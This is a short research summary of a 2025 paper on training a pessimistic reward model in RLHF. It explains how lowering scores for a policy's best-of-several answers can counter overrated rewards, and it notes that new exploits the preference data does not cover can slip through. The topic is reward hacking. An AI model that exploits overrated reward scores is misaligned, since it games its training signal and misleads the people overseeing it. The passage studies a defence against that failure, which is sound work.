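*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the reward model with the existing preference data. A policy picks high-scoring answers from several samples, and training lowers the reward model's scores for that policy's answers while keeping its predictions accurate on the original comparisons. This can reduce overrated scores both below and above the ceiling. But the original comparisons may not include anything similar to a new exploit, in which case only new judgements can show whether an answer deserved its score.
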